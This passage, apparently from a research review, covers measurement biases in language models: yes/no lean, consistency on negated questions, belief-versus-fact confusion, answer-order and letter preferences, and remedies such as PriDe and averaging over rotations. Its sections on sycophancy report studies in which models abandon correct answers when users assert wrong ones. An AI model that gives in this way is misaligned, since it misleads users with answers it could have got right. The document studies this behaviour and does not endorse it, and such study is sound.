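$$E=p_+ + p_- - 1=0.85+0.55-1=0.40$$

If the model's lean adds the same amount to both Yes probabilities, here 0.20, it cancels out of the balanced score. Subtracting it leaves 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to one. This method estimates the lean separately for each statement, which requires a second run, whereas corrections for the label prior usually estimate one lean for a whole set of statements. If the lean instead adds a constant to the difference of log-probabilities, the experimenter should take half the difference between the two log scores, $(1.73-0.20)/2\approx0.77$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68.

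A balanced score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because a model that gives Yes a probability of 0.99 on both questions gets the same score as one that gives it 0.5 on both. The excess is therefore worth reporting too. An excess of zero doesn't guarantee that the answers are true, since they can be consistent and wrong. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) treats this kind of consistency as a requirement for reading a model's stated probabilities as independent of wording, and distinguishes it from calibration.

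### Leaning towards Yes or No

Early chat models could fail this test on simple facts. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) mentions that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism. Larger tests have not found that models generally tend to answer yes.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) put 37,975 question variations about legal texts to five models, in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two options, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. Other versions asked whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, or whether it disagrees. In English, models gave 31 to 203 percent more answers against the first option, depending on the model, when asked the plain yes-or-no question instead of the neutral one. The models therefore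 leaned towards No, the opposite of acquiescence, which is a tendency to agree.

Four of the five also answered No to "Do you disagree?" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version, although No here means that the clause is valid. Braun concludes that models lean towards the word No in English, whatever it means. The German and Polish answers showed no clear pattern.

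The comparison for "Do you disagree?" is questionable. A model that classifies a clause as valid should answer No to this question, so the number of No answers should match the number of times it chose the first option, not the second. GPT-4o chose the first option for 2,129 of the 3,394 English questions but answered No to only 1,476 of the "disagree" versions. The table shows Braun's English counts as percentages, along with the excess of Yes answers calculated from the two opposite questions.

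| Model | First option, neutral question | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Excess of Yes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9 | 67.1 | 59.0 | 26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.7 | 41.7 | 78.4 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.9 | 75.3 | 52.7 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 38.0 | 92.1 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 41.8 | 56.5 | −2 |

By this measure four models leaned towards Yes, and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. All five favoured the first option less in every yes-or-no version than in the neutral one. This would also happen if the neutral question drew them towards the option it named first. Braun tested only one prompt per condition, so the direction of the bias depends on which comparison one trusts.

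A model's measured bias toward Yes or No can also depend on how one reads its answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In some items, for example, the labels were that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked Qwen3.8-27B whether it applied and whether it did not. Going by first-token probabilities, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, and the average excess of Yes was −0.26. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average excess was +0.05.

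The word "not" doesn't seem to be the main problem, because in the first-token test Qwen also gave too little probability to the statement that one of the other two labels applied, which means the same thing without a negation. Qwen was also no more consistent when it was more confident. Other models are more consistent. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model trained to return probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from a total of one by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.293 for Qwen's first-token probabilities and 0.122 for its stated ones. They cite an earlier comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for opposites added up to almost exactly one.

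Missing knowledge may explain some of the Noes. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the bias towards No was strongest when the model lacked the relevant fact. Asking for reasoning first increased the bias, while offering "I don't know" as an answer reduced it. Without that option, No is the closest available reply to "I can't confirm that", so a No to both questions may reflect missing knowledge more than trouble with negation.

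### Separating the word from the verdict

A model's lean towards Yes could come from the word itself, its position in the list of permitted answers, or the affirmative verdict it expresses. Huang (2026) separated these possibilities in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by asking ten frontier models about 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, listed the answers in both orders, and sometimes replaced Yes and No with neutral labels such as A and B.

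Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an excess of Yes of −0.91, close to the minimum of −1, so it answered No to almost everything. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an excess of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42. In a yes-or-no question, a tendency to agree and a tendency to avoid the word Yes can cancel out, so an excess near zero doesn't prove that a model has neither tendency.

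Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, which another model then classified. Two classifiers from different model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the texts that both scored. But moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, and the leans may be smaller for facts that a model has learned well.

Saying Yes to a clear statement and to its exact negation is an error, but some questions only look like exact negations. "Is it not correct that Dante was born in Florence?" is logically the negated question, but in conversation it invites the listener to agree that he was. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore uses forms such as "Is it false that...?", which suggest an answer less strongly. Answering No to both questions can also be reasonable if they assume something untrue, as "Was Dante's second wife born in Florence?" and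 "Was she born elsewhere?" do if Dante married only once.

### Beliefs that the user states

A user can also state a belief and ask about the belief instead of the fact. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions that tests whether models distinguish facts, beliefs and knowledge. It puts 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, into 13 templates. One template asks only whether the statement is true. Another has the user say "I believe that Dante was born in Rome" and then ask "Do I believe that Dante was born in Rome?". The correct answer is yes, whether or not Dante was born in Rome. The tested models confirmed 92.1 percent of true beliefs but only 54.4 percent of false ones.

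The team later tested 24 models. According to the press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards judged both true and false statements correctly about 91 percent of the time. They were still 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and corrected the user's facts instead. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that...", the reduction was only 1.6 percent. The newer models could therefore handle the word "believe" and had difficulty mainly when the user was the believer.

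In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person test on ten open models, with 18 expressions in place of "I believe". They measured how much higher accuracy was on true claims than on false ones. Averaged over the models, the difference was 28 points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models confirmed doubts about false claims more often than doubts about true ones.

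Users' stated confidence affected accuracy only at the top of the scale. When users said they were between 0 and 80 percent confident, the five largest models were right at least 73 percent of the time on both true and false claims. At 100 percent, the models' accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points, while their accuracy on true claims barely changed.

### The case for task confusion

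Nguyen and Salim attribute these failures to task confusion, in which the model answers whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. The reversed gap for doubt supports this explanation. A model that checks the claim will tend to say No when asked whether the user believes something false and Yes when asked whether the user doubts it, whereas a general reluctance to say Yes would lower accuracy on true and false claims alike.

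The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Nguyen and Salim had another language model classify a sample of the reasoning texts, and in 42.9 percent of them the model mainly checked the fact. When the claim was false, models answered correctly 25.1 percent of the time after this kind of reasoning, compared with 75.8 percent after other kinds. This is only a correlation, and something in the prompt could have caused both the fact-checking and the wrong answers.

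To test the cause more directly, they added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows the percentage of right answers on false claims. The first row averages the results for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive belief verbs | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
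| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

In every row, forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy and requiring it lowered accuracy. The models can therefore often confirm that someone holds a false belief once the prompt makes clear what the question is about. But just permitting fact-checking also raised accuracy, so part of the gain may come from mentioning fact-checking as something separate from the question.

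The correct answer in this test is also always Yes, so anything that makes a model say Yes more often raises its score, even if the model understands the task no better. Nguyen and Salim controlled for this in another experiment, where they reduced the attention (weight) a model gave to the words of the claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 percent. When the question was whether the same claims were true, and the correct answer was No, accuracy fell only from 83 to 80 percent. A general push towards Yes would have lowered it much more. The other nine models showed little improvement or mixed results, so this evidence applies mainly to one small model.

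Even when told not to fact-check, the models still failed on about a fifth of false beliefs and more than a third of false memories, so task confusion does not explain every error. Some of the remaining "No" answers for "vaguely remember" may be reasonable, because in ordinary English people can only remember things that happened. Someone who was never in Florence can believe they were there but, strictly speaking, cannot remember it. It is also odd to ask "Do I believe that?" right after saying so, and a listener might take the question as a request for a second opinion. All the results come from short English exchanges with open models, and the largest closed models may behave differently.

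### Confidence phrases inside a statement

An expression of belief can lower accuracy even when the prompt asks no question. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested models' knowledge of facts by comparing the probabilities of complete sentences, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They then added the same expression of belief, such as "possibly", "certainly" or "I'm 25% confident that", to every candidate sentence, so the true one should still have been the most probable.

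Accuracy fell with every addition. Averaged over 35 models, the loss was 1.4 points with "certainly", 2.7 with "possibly", 3.6 with "I'm 100% confident" and 5.6 with "I'm 0% confident". The largest drop was 15 points, for Gemma 7B with "I'm 25% confident".

Some of the loss at low confidence may be a reasonable response to the prompt. A person who is 0 percent confident that Marri died in a certain country probably has the wrong country in mind, so naming a wrong country is a natural way to continue the sentence. The results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B fit this explanation, since it lost 13.1 points at 0 percent confidence and only 3.5 at 100 percent. Gemma 7B lost about 13 points at both levels, so the unusual phrasing seems to have affected it more than the stated confidence did.

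### Asserting a wrong answer

Users often tell the model that its answer is wrong and theirs is right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one regressive and a change from wrong to right progressive. Only regressive changes are clearly harmful, and even then there may have been a reason for the change, since users sometimes have information the model lacks.

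A user's challenge can change a model's answer even when it contains no new information. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reversed 46 percent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

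In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) tried to isolate the effect of assertion. They tested seven open models on 100 multiple-choice questions in six African languages and kept the 1,415 cases in which a model's first answer was right. They then sent a follow-up in English that named a wrong option, either as a possible answer or as the correct one. Half of the versions also included an instruction to check the question independently. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong option, in percent, averaged over three wordings.

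| The follow-up presents the wrong option as | Without a request to check | With a request to check |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 54.1 | 26.8 |
| Correct | 74.7 | 67.0 |

Naming a wrong option as a possibility changed more than half of the answers. Calling it correct raised that share by about 20 points when the prompt didn't ask the model to check, and by about 40 when it did. The request to check protected answers well against a suggestion but only weakly against an assertion. Adding "verify independently" to make a prompt neutral therefore changes the result.

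The effect of assertion also depended on its wording. Replacing "Candidate answer:" with "Correct answer:" added 42.5 points, and replacing "A possible answer is" with "The correct answer is" added 28.5. Telling the model to "treat" the option "as the correct answer", rather than "consider" it "as the candidate answer", added 20.1. These figures are averages over prompts with and without the request to check. Not all of these switches are clearly errors. A model may interpret "Correct answer:" as an entry from an answer key, and "Treat it as the correct answer" is an instruction that the model follows by choosing that option.

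The average effect of assertion ranged from 9.2 points for one model to 47.0 for another. In a separate test in the Ghanaian language Twi, with follow-ups also in Twi, Qwen3 8B switched to the wrong option in 70.8 percent of 48 cases with the original wording of the user's assertion and in 4.2 percent with a paraphrase.

Awuni and colleagues also found that, on questions the models had first answered wrongly, endorsing a false option swayed them about as much as endorsing the true one. A model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling a good correction from a bad one, so this result doesn't necessarily show indifference to the truth.

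### How the user's wording persuades

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models with 19 ways of expressing a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. They counted a model as persuaded only if it rejected the true answer in one question and accepted the false one in another, so that a model that answers Yes to everything would not count.

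Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to an authority were among the more persuasive forms, while reports of someone else's belief and hedges such as "might be" were among the least persuasive. This ordering is partly reasonable, because a reference book is better evidence than a brother's opinion. But formal language and the tone people use with small children also made the models more likely to agree, although neither is evidence for the claim. Larger and instruction-tuned models were generally harder to persuade.

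A bare assertion can sway a model more often than an appeal to authority. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), five models that answer questions about images gave in to a bare assertion of the wrong answer 57.9 percent of the time, to an appeal to authority 45.1 percent of the time and to social pressure 39.8 percent of the time.

Much of this may depend on the exact sentences researchers write. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) compared a standard way of contradicting a right answer with 12 new versions, six by each of two writers. It used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. On average, the new versions led to fewer false answers than the standard one, by 13.2 points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22.3 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29.0 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For Qwen, individual versions ranged from 22.2 points below the standard to 8.3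 above it. Using only the standard contradiction would have made these models look considerably more sycophantic than most of the new versions did. The exact figures are uncertain because each model had only 23 to 37 eligible questions, but each writer's versions led to fewer false answers on average for all three models.

A model that gives in to the user may still be able to answer correctly. Dutta and colleagues took 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a false answer and asked the question again. With the whole conversation still in the prompt, the model answered correctly in 16 cases. When they replaced the conversation with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, it answered correctly in 42. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant.

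One safeguard against this is to ask again in a fresh conversation whenever the model changes its answer. Dutta and colleagues tried a version that asked the question twice, in two wordings, and kept the answer only if both replies agreed. In 200 tests with two models, the number of false answers that persisted fell from two to zero. But in another 200 tests, where the user's correction was right, the number of correct answers fell from 163 to zero, because the fresh conversations left out the user's evidence along with the pressure.

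## The order and lettering of answer options

Even when the user offers no opinion, the layout of the answer options can push a model towards one of them. A preference for the letter A raises every P(True) score, because A stands for True. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that on GPQA Diamond, changing the order of the options or the position of the correct one changed scores by more than 5 percentage points in most cases.

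### Letter preference and position preference

A model that often chooses option A may favour the letter or the first position. In an ordinary list, A always comes first, so the two preferences can't be told apart. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) separated them in tests of 20 models, including several versions of Llama and GPT-3.5.

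Moving all the correct answers to the same letter changed models' scores. On MMLU, Llama 30B scored 53.1 percent with the options in their original order, 68.2 percent with every correct answer at A, and 41.2 percent with every correct answer at D. The favoured letter differed between models. GPT-3.5 scored highest with every correct answer at C (74.2 percent) and lowest with every correct answer at D (60.9 percent).

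Zheng and colleagues measured this bias by computing accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies. The table shows this standard deviation, or letter spread, in percentage points for GPT-3.5 with three ways of presenting the options.

| Presentation | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in order | 5.5 | 3.3 |
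| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 |

When the letters were shuffled, a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter could appear at any position, so a preference for a position averaged out. The spread hardly changed, which suggests that the letters caused most of it. When the letters were removed, only a preference for a position could remain, and the spread almost disappeared. But GPT-3.5 then had to write out its chosen option instead of a single letter, which may explain part of the drop.

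In the other models, removing the letters usually reduced the spread, but a sizeable part of it remained in Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, and the spread rose slightly in two Llama 2 models on MMLU and ARC. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter preference was the main cause and that position preference varied with the model and the task.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, reached a different conclusion by changing the letters and the order separately. In one experiment they kept the options in place and reversed the letters, so that they ran from D to A. In another they reversed the options but let each keep its letter. On ARC-Challenge, reversing the letters changed 5.0 percent of the answers of Google's PaLM 2, and reversing the order changed 14.4 percent. Across six benchmarks and three models (PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5), order had the larger effect in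 17 of 18 cases. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

The two results may be compatible, because Zheng and colleagues measured an overall lean towards particular positions, while Wei and colleagues counted how many answers changed. If reversing the list moves some answers towards the front and others towards the back, many answers change but no position gains much overall.

Models also do not all favour the same position. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. Letters can even reduce a position preference. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models wrote multiple-choice questions, they put the correct answer first more often if the letters were removed.

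### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability of a letter $d$ is the product of a preference for that letter and a belief about the option it labels:

$$p_I(d)\propto P_{\text{prior}}(d)\,P_{\text{content}}(o_I(d))$$

Here $I$ is the order of the options and $o_I(d)$ is the option labelled $d$ in that order. To estimate the preference, the experimenter asks a question with $K$ options $K$ times, rotating the options so that each one has every letter once. The average log-probability of each letter then gives the prior:

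$$P_{\text{prior}}(d)\propto\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{I}\log p_I(d)\right)$$

This works because every letter has labelled every option once. The beliefs about the options therefore add the same total to each letter's sum, and normalising the results removes this total.

Suppose a model is asked whether Dante was born in Rome or Florence. With Rome as A and Florence as B, it gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40, so it answers Rome. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.86 and B 0.14. The estimated prior is then about 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Dividing the first pair of probabilities by the prior gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for Rome and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for Florence, so the corrected answer is Florence, with a probability of 0.67.

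Like the corrections for Yes and No, PriDe divides the model's probability for each answer by an estimate of its prior, which here is the model's preference for each letter regardless of content. But an uneven mix of correct letters cannot distort PriDe's estimate, because the rotation pairs each option with every letter.

To save computation, PriDe estimates the prior from a small share of the questions, such as 5 percent, and applies the average to the rest. With four options, this takes about 1.15 runs per question. In the 2023 tests, it reduced the letter spread and corrected more answers than it made wrong. It mostly changed low-confidence answers. A prior estimated on one subject also worked reasonably well on others. These results are dated, since the models tested were Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon and GPT-3.5.

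### Flip rate and positional skew

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) showed how a model's overall lean is related to the number of its answers that change. The model answers each question once per rotation of the options, and the flip rate $F$ is the share of questions for which its chosen option changes at least once. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. It chose A in all four orders, so it chose a different option each time and was right only once.

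If a model chooses the same option in every order, its answers fall once on each letter. Such a question contributes equally to all the letters, so only flipped questions can make the overall shares uneven. Let $g_r$ be the share of the flipped questions' answers that fall on letter $r$, and $f_r$ the same share for all questions. Then

$$f_r=(1-F)\frac{1}{K}+F\,g_r$$

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides gives

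$$f_r-\frac{1}{K}=F\left(g_r-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Every letter's deviation from an equal share is therefore $F$ times its deviation among the flipped questions, and the same holds for the standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{SD}(f)=F\times\mathrm{SD}(g)$$

The standard deviation of $g$ is the positional skew, which measures how unevenly the flipped questions' answers are distributed across the letters. Rotating the options changes an option's letter and position together, so the skew includes both preference for a letter and preference for a position.

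Suppose a model has a flip rate of 0.4 on questions with four options, and the answers to the flipped questions fall on A, B, C and D with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The skew is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2+3\times0.05^2}{4}}\approx0.087$$

and the product is $0.4\times0.087\approx0.035$. The direct calculation agrees. Over all questions, A receives $0.6\times0.25+0.4\times0.4=0.31$ of the answers and each other letter 0.23, and these four shares have a standard deviation of 0.035.

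A second model could have the same overall unevenness with a flip rate of only 0.1, if 85 percent of its answers to flipped questions fell on A and 5 percent on each other letter. A score based only on overall unevenness can therefore be the same for a model that often changes its answer, with a slight lean towards A, and one that seldom changes its answer but nearly always chooses A when it does.

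The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any model as long as the orders are balanced, meaning that every option appears equally often at every position. Both factors can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. With four randomly chosen orders, the product typically differed from the true unevenness by about a sixth. Testing only four rotations also misses some flips. For the models that Ok and colleagues tested in all 24 orders, the average flip rate was 47 percent over all the orders and 38 percent over the rotations alone.

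### Which answers flip

Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They took the most probable letter as the answer. Across model-benchmark pairs, flip rate and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.95, so more accurate models tended to change their answers less often. Positional skew had a weaker correlation with accuracy, at −0.33.

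Some of the first correlation is unavoidable. A flipped question has at least one wrong answer among its $K$ answers, so the flip rate cannot exceed $K$ times the error rate. With four options and 95 percent accuracy, at most 20 percent of questions can flip. At 75 percent accuracy or lower, this limit has no effect on four-option questions, but the correlation in that range was still −0.88.

Flips were most common when the two leading options had similar probabilities. The gap between these probabilities in a single order separated flipped from stable questions with a median AUROC of 0.85, so someone who asks only once can treat a near-tie as a warning that reordering the options may change the answer. Near-ties also predicted flips among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so they indicate more than a likely mistake. Answers to the flipped questions leaned towards the letters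 favoured by the prior that PriDe estimated.

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, measured a model's uncertainty independently of option order by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option and converting the results into probabilities. On questions with 20 options, shuffling the list changed more than a third of Qwen3-8B's answers when the leading option's probability was below 0.8 by this measure, but only 7 percent when it was at least 0.999. When the model saw the whole list, its average confidence ranged only from 93 to 99.5 percent across these groups. A high probability in a single order is therefore weak evidence that the answer would stay the same in another order.

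They also rearranged only the three leading options among their own positions, which changed 14.0 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers. Shuffling the other 17 options while the leading three kept their letters and positions changed 15.3 percent. A fixed preference for a letter or position among the leading options cannot explain this second result, which also contradicts PriDe's assumption that the belief about an option does not depend on how the others are arranged.

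The effect grows with the number of options. On a set of banking questions, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that changed after one shuffle rose from 4.7 percent with two options to 17.0 percent with 20. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, report a much steeper rise for the OpenAI Decisions API, a system that returns probabilities over a list of options without writing text. They measured worst-case accuracy, counting a question as right only if the API answered it correctly in every order they tried. This was 97.8 percent of the API's average accuracy with four options and 44.2 percent with 151.

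Part of that drop comes from how it was measured. Liu and colleagues tried as many orders as there were options, so the answer to a question with 151 options had to stay stable across 151 orders instead of four. Huang and colleagues shuffled the options only once, whatever the length of the list, so the smaller increase they found is better evidence that long lists make a single answer less stable.

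### Reasoning and newer models

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions, first asking for only a letter and then for brief reasoning followed by a letter. The table shows accuracy and flip rate in percent, and letter spread in percentage points. Each cell gives the letter-only result, followed by the result with reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Letter spread |
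|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.84 → 89.12 | 20.26 → 13.07 | 2.02 → 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.47 → 86.75 | 22.54 → 21.25 | 0.42 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.30 → 75.26 | 31.23 → 33.77 | 2.29 → 3.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.12 → 65.61 | 54.74 → 53.25 | 5.56 → 0.81 |

Only GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate changed clearly. Llama's answers changed about as often as before, but its accuracy no longer depended much on which letter was correct. On the easier ARC-Challenge questions, reasoning lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate from 6.1 to 3.8 percent and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 8.4 to 11.0 percent.

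Reasoning can also strengthen a position preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small open models made economic choices with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the estimated bias became much stronger in three of them, and in Qwen3 8B it became stronger and reversed direction. Having a model write its answer may still be safer than inferring the answer from first-token probabilities. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which, when the two methods disagreed, reordering the options affected written answers less.

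In commercial systems, some answer changes after reordering may be noise that would also appear if the same prompt were repeated. To check this, Ok and colleagues asked three newer OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions with the options in four orders, and repeated the first order. The table shows the percentage of answers that differed.

| Model | Across four orders | Same order, asked twice | Two different orders |
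|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2 | 16.8 | 21.0 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as repeating the question unchanged. Order had a detectable effect only on GPT-6 Luna. Variation between repeated runs may also have inflated Hanna and Feng's flip rates. They set the temperature to zero, but hosted models can vary even then, and they repeated prompts for only 100 questions per benchmark.

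Huang and colleagues found no such noise in GPT-6 Luna, perhaps because they queried it differently. It gave identical answers to repeated requests, but shuffling the options changed 13.2 percent of its answers on average over five datasets, and 27.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. Shuffling changed an average of 5.3 percent of answers from Jev 1.13 and 9.8 percent from Mercury Decide, both commercial decision models. Neither team tested the largest models from Anthropic or Google.

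A strong model may pass such a test because the questions are easy. *Bits or permutations?* cites a July 2026 study that tested four commercial models and could detect a position bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. Above that range, there were too few wrong answers to reveal a bias.

### What the remedies fix and cost

The costs in the table are for a question with four options.

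| Remedy | Main effect | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | Reduces the lean towards certain letters | About 1.15 with PriDe |
| Combining an order with its reverse | Reduces flips and part of the lean | 2 |
| Averaging or voting over all rotations | Reduces flips and the lean | 4 |
| Answering before seeing the options | Reduces flips in some models | 2 |
| Judging each option singly | Removes all effects of order | 4 |

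In the tests by Ok and colleagues, PriDe reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged, because it stopped the answer from changing on some questions but caused it to change on nearly as many others.

Wei and colleagues present the options in one order and in reverse, then multiply the two probabilities that each option receives. With four options, the one at A moves to D and the one at B moves to C. The method therefore cancels a preference that falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. The table compares this method with PriDe on questions with at least four options. The accuracy range is the difference in accuracy between placing all the correct answers at the letter where the model scores highest and at the letter where it scores lowest. Rank reversals are the share of model pairs whose order by accuracy changes between rotations.

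| Method | Accuracy range, in points | Rank reversals | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | 15.4% | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 |

PriDe and the two-order method look about equally good on accuracy range alone. But PriDe did not make the ranking of models any more stable, which also matters to someone comparing them.

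Using all the rotations takes more queries, and the benefit depends on how one combines the answers. In the radiator example, a majority vote fails because each of the four options gets one vote. Averaging the probabilities works because "Heat" still had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in the three orders that Phi-3 mini got wrong, while each wrong option had a high probability in only one order. Hanna and Feng used a majority vote because the interfaces they used did not return full probabilities, and it raised accuracy on MMLU by only 0.3 to 2.8 points.

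Averaging over the rotations also leaves some dependence on order, because the starting order determines which orders the rotations produce. Shuffling the options before rotating them changed 11.6 percent of Qwen3-8B's averaged answers over the five datasets, compared with 22.8 percent without averaging. Averaging over every possible order would remove this dependence, but it takes 24 runs with four options and about $2.4\times10^{18}$ with 20.

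Hanna and Feng asked the model for a short free answer before it saw the options, then had the same model match that answer to the list. GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU fell from 20.3 to 12.6 percent with almost no change in accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B's flip rate barely changed, and its accuracy fell by 5.8 points. The matching step still uses a lettered list, so order can affect it, especially when the free answer fits none of the options well. Some questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", also make little sense without their options.

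Hanna and Feng removed the list by showing the model one option at a time, asking for a score from 0 to 100, and choosing the option with the highest score. Many scores were tied because most models gave multiples of five. For 21 percent of the MMLU questions, whether Llama 3.1 8B was right depended on how the experimenters broke a tie. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave finer scores, the figure was 5 percent.

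This method fails on options such as "all of the above", which the model cannot judge without seeing the other options. On the 78 MMLU questions with such an option, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 53.8 percent when it saw one option at a time and 75.6 percent when it saw the full list. The other three models scored 11 to 23 points lower with single options than with the full list. Such options can also make a method look biased towards a position when it is not. The correct ones were nearly always option D, so accuracy was low for D even though the model never saw any letters.

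Huang and colleagues combined single judgements with a comparison in a method called Runoff. It scores each option alone, keeps at least the top three, and averages the model's answers over all rotations of that short list. The single scores determine the order of the short list, so shuffling the original options changed none of the answers of the two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. Accuracy averaged 69.0 percent over both models and the five datasets, compared with 63.3 percent for single judgements alone. Averaging over all rotations of the full list was still 1.0 to 1.6 points more accurate than Runoff, mainly because Runoff's first step sometimes discarded the right answer on reasoning questions.

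With access to the model's internals, one can get the same independence from order in a single run. Liu and colleagues tested tree attention, in which the model reads each option with the question but without the other options. This lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points when applied to an already trained decision model, but a model trained with tree attention lost no accuracy. Prior correction and training on shuffled options had little effect in their tests.

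### Stable answers that are wrong

As with rewording, a stable answer can still be wrong. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. For about two in five of the questions whose answers stopped changing with the order, the stable answer was wrong, and the disagreement that could have warned a user was gone. In nine out of ten of these cases, the wrong answer was the option the model had already chosen most often across the different orders.

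Hanna and Feng replaced the model in the matching step with a program that compared texts. Neither the free answer nor the program depended on the order of the options, so the flip rate was zero. But GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 81.8 to 46.7 percent, because the program often failed to match a free answer to the right option. A majority vote over a fixed set of orders also has a flip rate of zero by definition, whatever its accuracy.

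A model may give a stable, correct answer without knowing the answer to the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested whether three models could pick the right answers to 400 legal questions from the options alone. Placing the correct option at each of the four letters in turn and averaging the results changed the scores by at most 2.2 points. The models had therefore recognised something in the wording of the correct options, which reordering cannot remove.

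## When the subject matter sways the verdict

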